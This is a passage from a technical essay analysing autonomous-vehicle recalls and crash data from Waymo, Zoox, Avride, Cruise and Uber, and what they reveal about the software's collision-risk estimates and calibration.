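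Avride filed its recall in August and gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". That wording describes the Avride car's manoeuvre but doesn't specify whether the software had missed the car in the next lane, expected it to give way, or predicted its movement correctly and accepted the risk. The computed risk would have been low in the first two cases. In the third, it would have been high and the planner would have been at fault.

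Avride's updates between January and March restricted sideways manoeuvres and blocked lane changes whenever the software identified a possible conflict. This is a fixed rule on top of the planner, similar in spirit to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It can still fail if the software has not detected the other car. A later update warns the operator of an impending collision.

Two other recalls concern perception, though neither manufacturer reported a collision. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars had driven into freeway construction zones, some because they failed to recognise the zones and others because they gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Five cars did this in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, another sign that cars with the same software fail together. A closed lane usually contains little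 traffic, so a collision probability based on tracked road users could have stayed close to zero as the cars drove in.

Waymo's update improved recognition and made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, where before they had to be sure. In November the company issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

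In the second case, a Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at the scene of a fire on 20 June, then braked hard and stopped. Zoox acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software might not detect such smoke. If the software doesn't detect that the car's view is blocked, it will treat the space behind the smoke as empty. Zoox released an update in July.

### Confident assumptions and noisy measurements

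In the five cases from 2018 to 2025, the software was tracking the road user or vehicle before the collision. Each report describes a wrong assumption about what an object was or would do, and none attributes the collision to measurement noise. The software assumed that an unknown object would stay still, that a car in a right-turn lane would turn right, that the back of a bus would follow the front, that a truck would move in the direction it was facing, and that a creeping car would keep going. Most of these assumptions are correct nearly all the time, which is probably why they passed testing.

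The reports are a biased sample, though. Noise tends to cause brief errors, which lead to needless braking more often than to crashes. In Jansson and Gustafsson's early Volvo, for example, bad measurements seemed to explain all the false alarms. Most needless braking doesn't lead to a recall. Manufacturers also choose how to describe their defects, and "inaccurate prediction" can cover faults in the tracker or planner too. The evidence supports the pattern for crashes that led to public reports, but it can't show how common each kind of error is on the road.

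If the pattern holds, making the covariance larger is a poor remedy, because it spreads probability around the wrong path and can leave the right one almost as unlikely as before. It would help more to include a few simple alternatives in every forecast, such as "continues as it has been moving" and "stops", each with a probability of at least, say, 0.05. In the Las Vegas case, the computed risk would then have been about 0.05. With the penalties used in the section on braking, that justifies slowing down but not an emergency stop, which had a threshold of 0.09. However, the vehicle would also slow down for many cars that behave as predicted.

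### Crashes that a better estimate would not have prevented

A collision-risk estimate can prevent a crash only if the car has a safer plan available than its current one. A car waiting at a red light with traffic around it often has no safer plan. In that case, even a perfect estimate would not prevent a crash if a driver approached from behind without braking.

Other drivers caused a large share of the recorded crashes. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test vehicles were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, not counting the Tempe crash. The NTSB found that another vehicle struck the Uber vehicle in 33 of them, 25 times from behind and eight times from the side. Better forecasts might have avoided some of the sideswipes, and smoother braking some of the rear-end crashes, but the totals don't show how many.

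Unnecessary braking can contribute to crashes. Zoox told NHTSA about a crash in Las Vegas on 24 April 2024, in which its test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside and a motorcycle hit it from behind. The motorcyclist had been accelerating, apparently to overtake. The software had probably overestimated the risk posed by the cyclist, and this error helped cause the collision with the motorcycle.

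Sometimes the collision estimate matters only after the first impact. On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider hit a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi could hardly have prevented that, but it then began to move, although it did not touch the rider. Zoox explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that at very low speed its software could lose track of a person lying next to the vehicle. The estimated collision probability would then have been zero even though the person was within reach of the wheels. A tracker that accounts for the sensors' poor view of that area would keep the person's existence probability high, and the vehicle would stay stopped. Zoox updated its software within two weeks.

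On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw that person into the path of a Cruise vehicle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* records that the Cruise vehicle stopped and then tried to pull over. The recall covered the subsystem that detects collisions. Recognising where the pedestrian was after the first impact mattered a great deal, though a better forecast of the pedestrian's motion before it might have changed little.

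### What fleet crash rates show about the estimates

Individual crashes are weak evidence of how safe a fleet is. Waymo compared its crash rate over more than 270 million driverless miles, through June 2026, with that of human drivers in the same cities. Its cars were in 841 fewer crashes with injuries, or 82% fewer, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes and that human drivers would have had about 1,025 over the same distance.

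For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95%, or 55 fewer by Waymo's count. Waymo's cars had only about three such crashes, so chance alone leaves the true reduction uncertain, between 85% and 99%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The two analyses differ in size and in the crashes they count, but both indicate that Waymo's cars crash much less often than people do.

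Neither result shows that the cars' internal risk estimates are calibrated. Suppose one vehicle computes correct collision probabilities and brakes when they reach 0.01, while another computes probabilities ten times too high, capped at 1, and brakes when they reach 0.1. Both brake at the same moments and have the same crash rate, although only the first is calibrated. A vehicle can also make up for poor estimates by driving slowly, leaving large gaps or avoiding difficult roads.

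Crashes are also too rare to test the estimates against. At an assumed average of 20 mph, the fleet's 270 million miles contain nearly 10 billion manoeuvres of 5 s, so about one in 50 million ended in an injury crash. Software that assigned that risk to every manoeuvre would match the fleet's record on average, even though it gave the same figure for an empty road and for a car swerving into the lane. In any road test, the vehicle's own braking also prevents most of the collisions that high estimates predicted.

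A fleet's average crash rate can also hide places or situations where the vehicles perform poorly. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the study's overall result. The towed pickup is a smaller example, because two minor collisions hardly change a fleet's crash rate, even if the software was wrong every time it met such a vehicle.

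Better evidence would have to come from the estimates themselves, which manufacturers rarely publish. The recall form has fields for the defect, its cause, the number of vehicles affected, the chronology and the remedy, but none for mode probabilities, covariances or braking thresholds. Cruise marked the cause "not reported" for both of its prediction failures, and Waymo did the same for the towed pickup, though both companies described the defect elsewhere on the form. Companies also have commercial and legal reasons not to disclose more, since a record of a high computed risk just before a crash could be used against them in court.

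The Tempe investigation went further because Uber gave the NTSB a comprehensive dataset and a playback of the sensor data. The resulting timeline lists each classification and predicted path, but no probabilities. If manufacturers had to report the probability of each path predicted in the ten seconds before a crash, investigators could tell whether the software had predicted the path the other road user actually took, and what probability it had assigned to that path.
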